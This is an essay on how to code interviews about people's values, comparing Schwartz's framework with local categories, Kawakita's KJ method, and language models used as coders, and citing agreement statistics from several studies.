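Some researchers, citing work on ubuntu, argue that Western data lead models to treat people as separate individuals with private plans, and that the models therefore portray African family ties as either a deficiency or a charming custom. This explanation is hard to assess because a story about an African character with a private career plan could also count as evidence of Western individualism. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which stories a model without the bias would write.

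McKenna and Tshuma also draw on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who defends "epistemic freedom", the right to develop one's own ways of interpreting the world. Ndlovu-Gatsheni objects to a division of labour in which African scholars collect data and scholars in Europe and North America use the data to build theories. A project that collects interviews in Durban and codes them with a framework from Jerusalem fits that description, even if every label is accurate. The remedy would be to involve South African researchers in choosing the categories, though they might still choose Schwartz's framework.

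### Different frameworks can't make every label right

Several frameworks can describe the father accurately, but some labels would still be wrong. One coder could write "Benevolence" and another "passing on what his parents gave him", and both could be right. "Stimulation" would be wrong, because nothing in the story suggests that he wanted excitement.

Labels from different lists can also lead to contradictory predictions. "Benevolence", from Schwartz's list, suggests that the father would have bought the flat even if nobody would ever have known, whereas "Fear of gossip", which might come from a local list, suggests that he wouldn't have.

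Davidson accepts that the truth of a sentence depends on the language it belongs to, but says this is still "as objective as can be". Likewise, whether the father acted out of Conformity depends on how Schwartz defines the word, but once that definition is fixed, the answer depends only on the father.

Some cases have no single right description. Davidson thinks that when other people seem to differ from us, no evidence can force us to say that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs. If the Rohingya mother who hopes for an honest son sees honesty as a religious matter, a coder could say that she has a religious concept of honesty, or that she has the ordinary concept and believes God commands it. Either description would be acceptable, but it would be a mistake to record that religion has nothing to do with her hope.

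### Extending Schwartz's list

Researchers who want a common framework can add to it where it doesn't fit. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* used ValueCompass, a Schwartz-based list, to code how 1,500 people wanted AI to behave. The paper added two codes, one for whether AI should seem human and one for whether it should seek a relationship with the user. It also changed three existing codes, for example by extending the code for pleasure to cover humour.

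The code for seeming human was one of the most useful. Coders applied it to 229 answers. People wanted AI to seem human in 131 of them, didn't in 76, and had mixed views in 22. Without the code, many of these answers would have been filed under friendliness or left out, and the disagreement would have been much harder to see. Nobody asked for several of the values already on the list, including wealth and inner harmony.

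Agreement between coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was moderate:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, on a tenth of the answers | 0.49 |
| A person and the model, on the same answers | 0.55 |
| A person and the model, on all the answers | 0.51 |

The model therefore agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. That may overstate how well the model did, because the first coder had seen its labels before coding the full set. The second coder hadn't, so this problem doesn't affect the 0.49.

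Changing a code also makes the results less comparable with those of other studies. "Social order" in Schwartz's work refers to the stability of society, but here it meant restrictions on what an AI will say. The 106 people who asked for such restrictions can't be compared with people who value social order in a Schwartz survey.

Adding codes also doesn't help when an existing code is too broad. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people wanted cited sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted unpopular opinions that they thought AI was suppressing.

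### Letting the categories come from the interviews

Another option is to start without a predefined list. When *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* let a model build its own codebook, the early codes were coherent. As the model read more answers, the codes became too broad or overlapped, and it rarely corrected them. The study notes that attempts with more human supervision have generally gone better.

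*Computational KJ-Hō* (Ban, 2026) reports on a system by Wen and colleagues that derived categories from 40,000 characters of Chinese interviews. The system scored 0.904 on a measure of quality, compared with 0.883 for manual coding. Wen and colleagues devised the measure themselves, so it is hard to say whether a difference of 0.02 matters.

Ban wants to build such a system on the KJ method, which the Japanese geographer and anthropologist Jiro Kawakita described in 1967 and named after his initials. A team using it works in four steps:

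1. They break the material into single pieces of information and write each one on a card.
2. They put cards that seem close in meaning together and give each group a heading.
3. They arrange the groups on a large surface and draw the relations between them, such as cause or opposition.
4. They turn the diagram into prose, check it together and revise it until they agree.

The father's interview might produce the cards "teeth can wait" and "my parents did it too". The team might group the first with another parent's "haven't bought a coat in six years", under the heading "going without". Only then would the team ask whether "going without" is a form of Benevolence, because Kawakita's rule is that the groups must come from the cards and not from a theory the team already holds.

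Ban proposes using a language model to group the cards because teams can handle only about 100 to 200. The model would first learn from a large collection of marketing texts, including company histories. Ban calls the approach "analyst-bias-free" but admits that every model inherits premises from its data. Marketing texts could lead the model to group the father's remarks by what they reveal about him as a customer. People have a milder version of the same problem, since cards that feel close to one team may not feel close to another.

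Ban proposes a design but hasn't yet tested it. The preliminary evidence comes partly from 779 reviews of sake, which models labelled with preset categories, so it reveals little about the KJ method. Agreement with human labels was 0.091 for GPT-3.5 and 0.317 for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, but GPT-4o-mini's labels led to the same three groups of customers as the human analysis. A model can apparently get the broad groups right while mislabelling many individual reviews. That may be good enough for marketing sake, but not for explaining an individual's motives, such as why one father bought a flat.

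### Reporting two frameworks

A researcher can also report local and common categories together. The father's interview might produce a record like this:

| What he said | Category from the interviews | Schwartz's ten |
|---|---|---|
| He put the flat ahead of his teeth | Going without for one's child | Benevolence |
| His own parents did the same | Passing on what one received | Tradition |

A reader could use the right-hand column to compare him with fathers elsewhere, and the middle column to see that "Tradition" here means gratitude rather than a fondness for old customs.

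Models make it fairly easy to apply different value frameworks. ValueLlama, the specialised model that first labelled the Russian texts, can classify whether a statement supports any value a researcher names. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 50 values that weren't in its training data. The model correctly identified whether a statement was relevant to a value 90% of the time, and whether it supported or opposed the value 91.5% of the time.

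Ye and colleagues also compared how well four value frameworks predicted the safety of 17 language models. Schwartz's framework predicted it less well than the categories of a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede. This result doesn't show which framework better explains people, but researchers could run a similar comparison with interviews, testing which framework better predicts what the speakers do next.

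If the same reader applies two frameworks, reporting both results won't reveal that reader's errors. When Ye and colleagues measured values in 791 blogs, they compared their method's scores with those of an older tool that counts value-related words. Both tools used Schwartz's categories, yet their scores for the same higher-order group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09.

The two sets of labels should also come from separate coders. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the person who saw the model's labels beforehand noticed becoming quicker to see obedience in the answers. Similarly, a coder who has just labeled the father's remark about his parents "Tradition" may find it harder to see gratitude in it.
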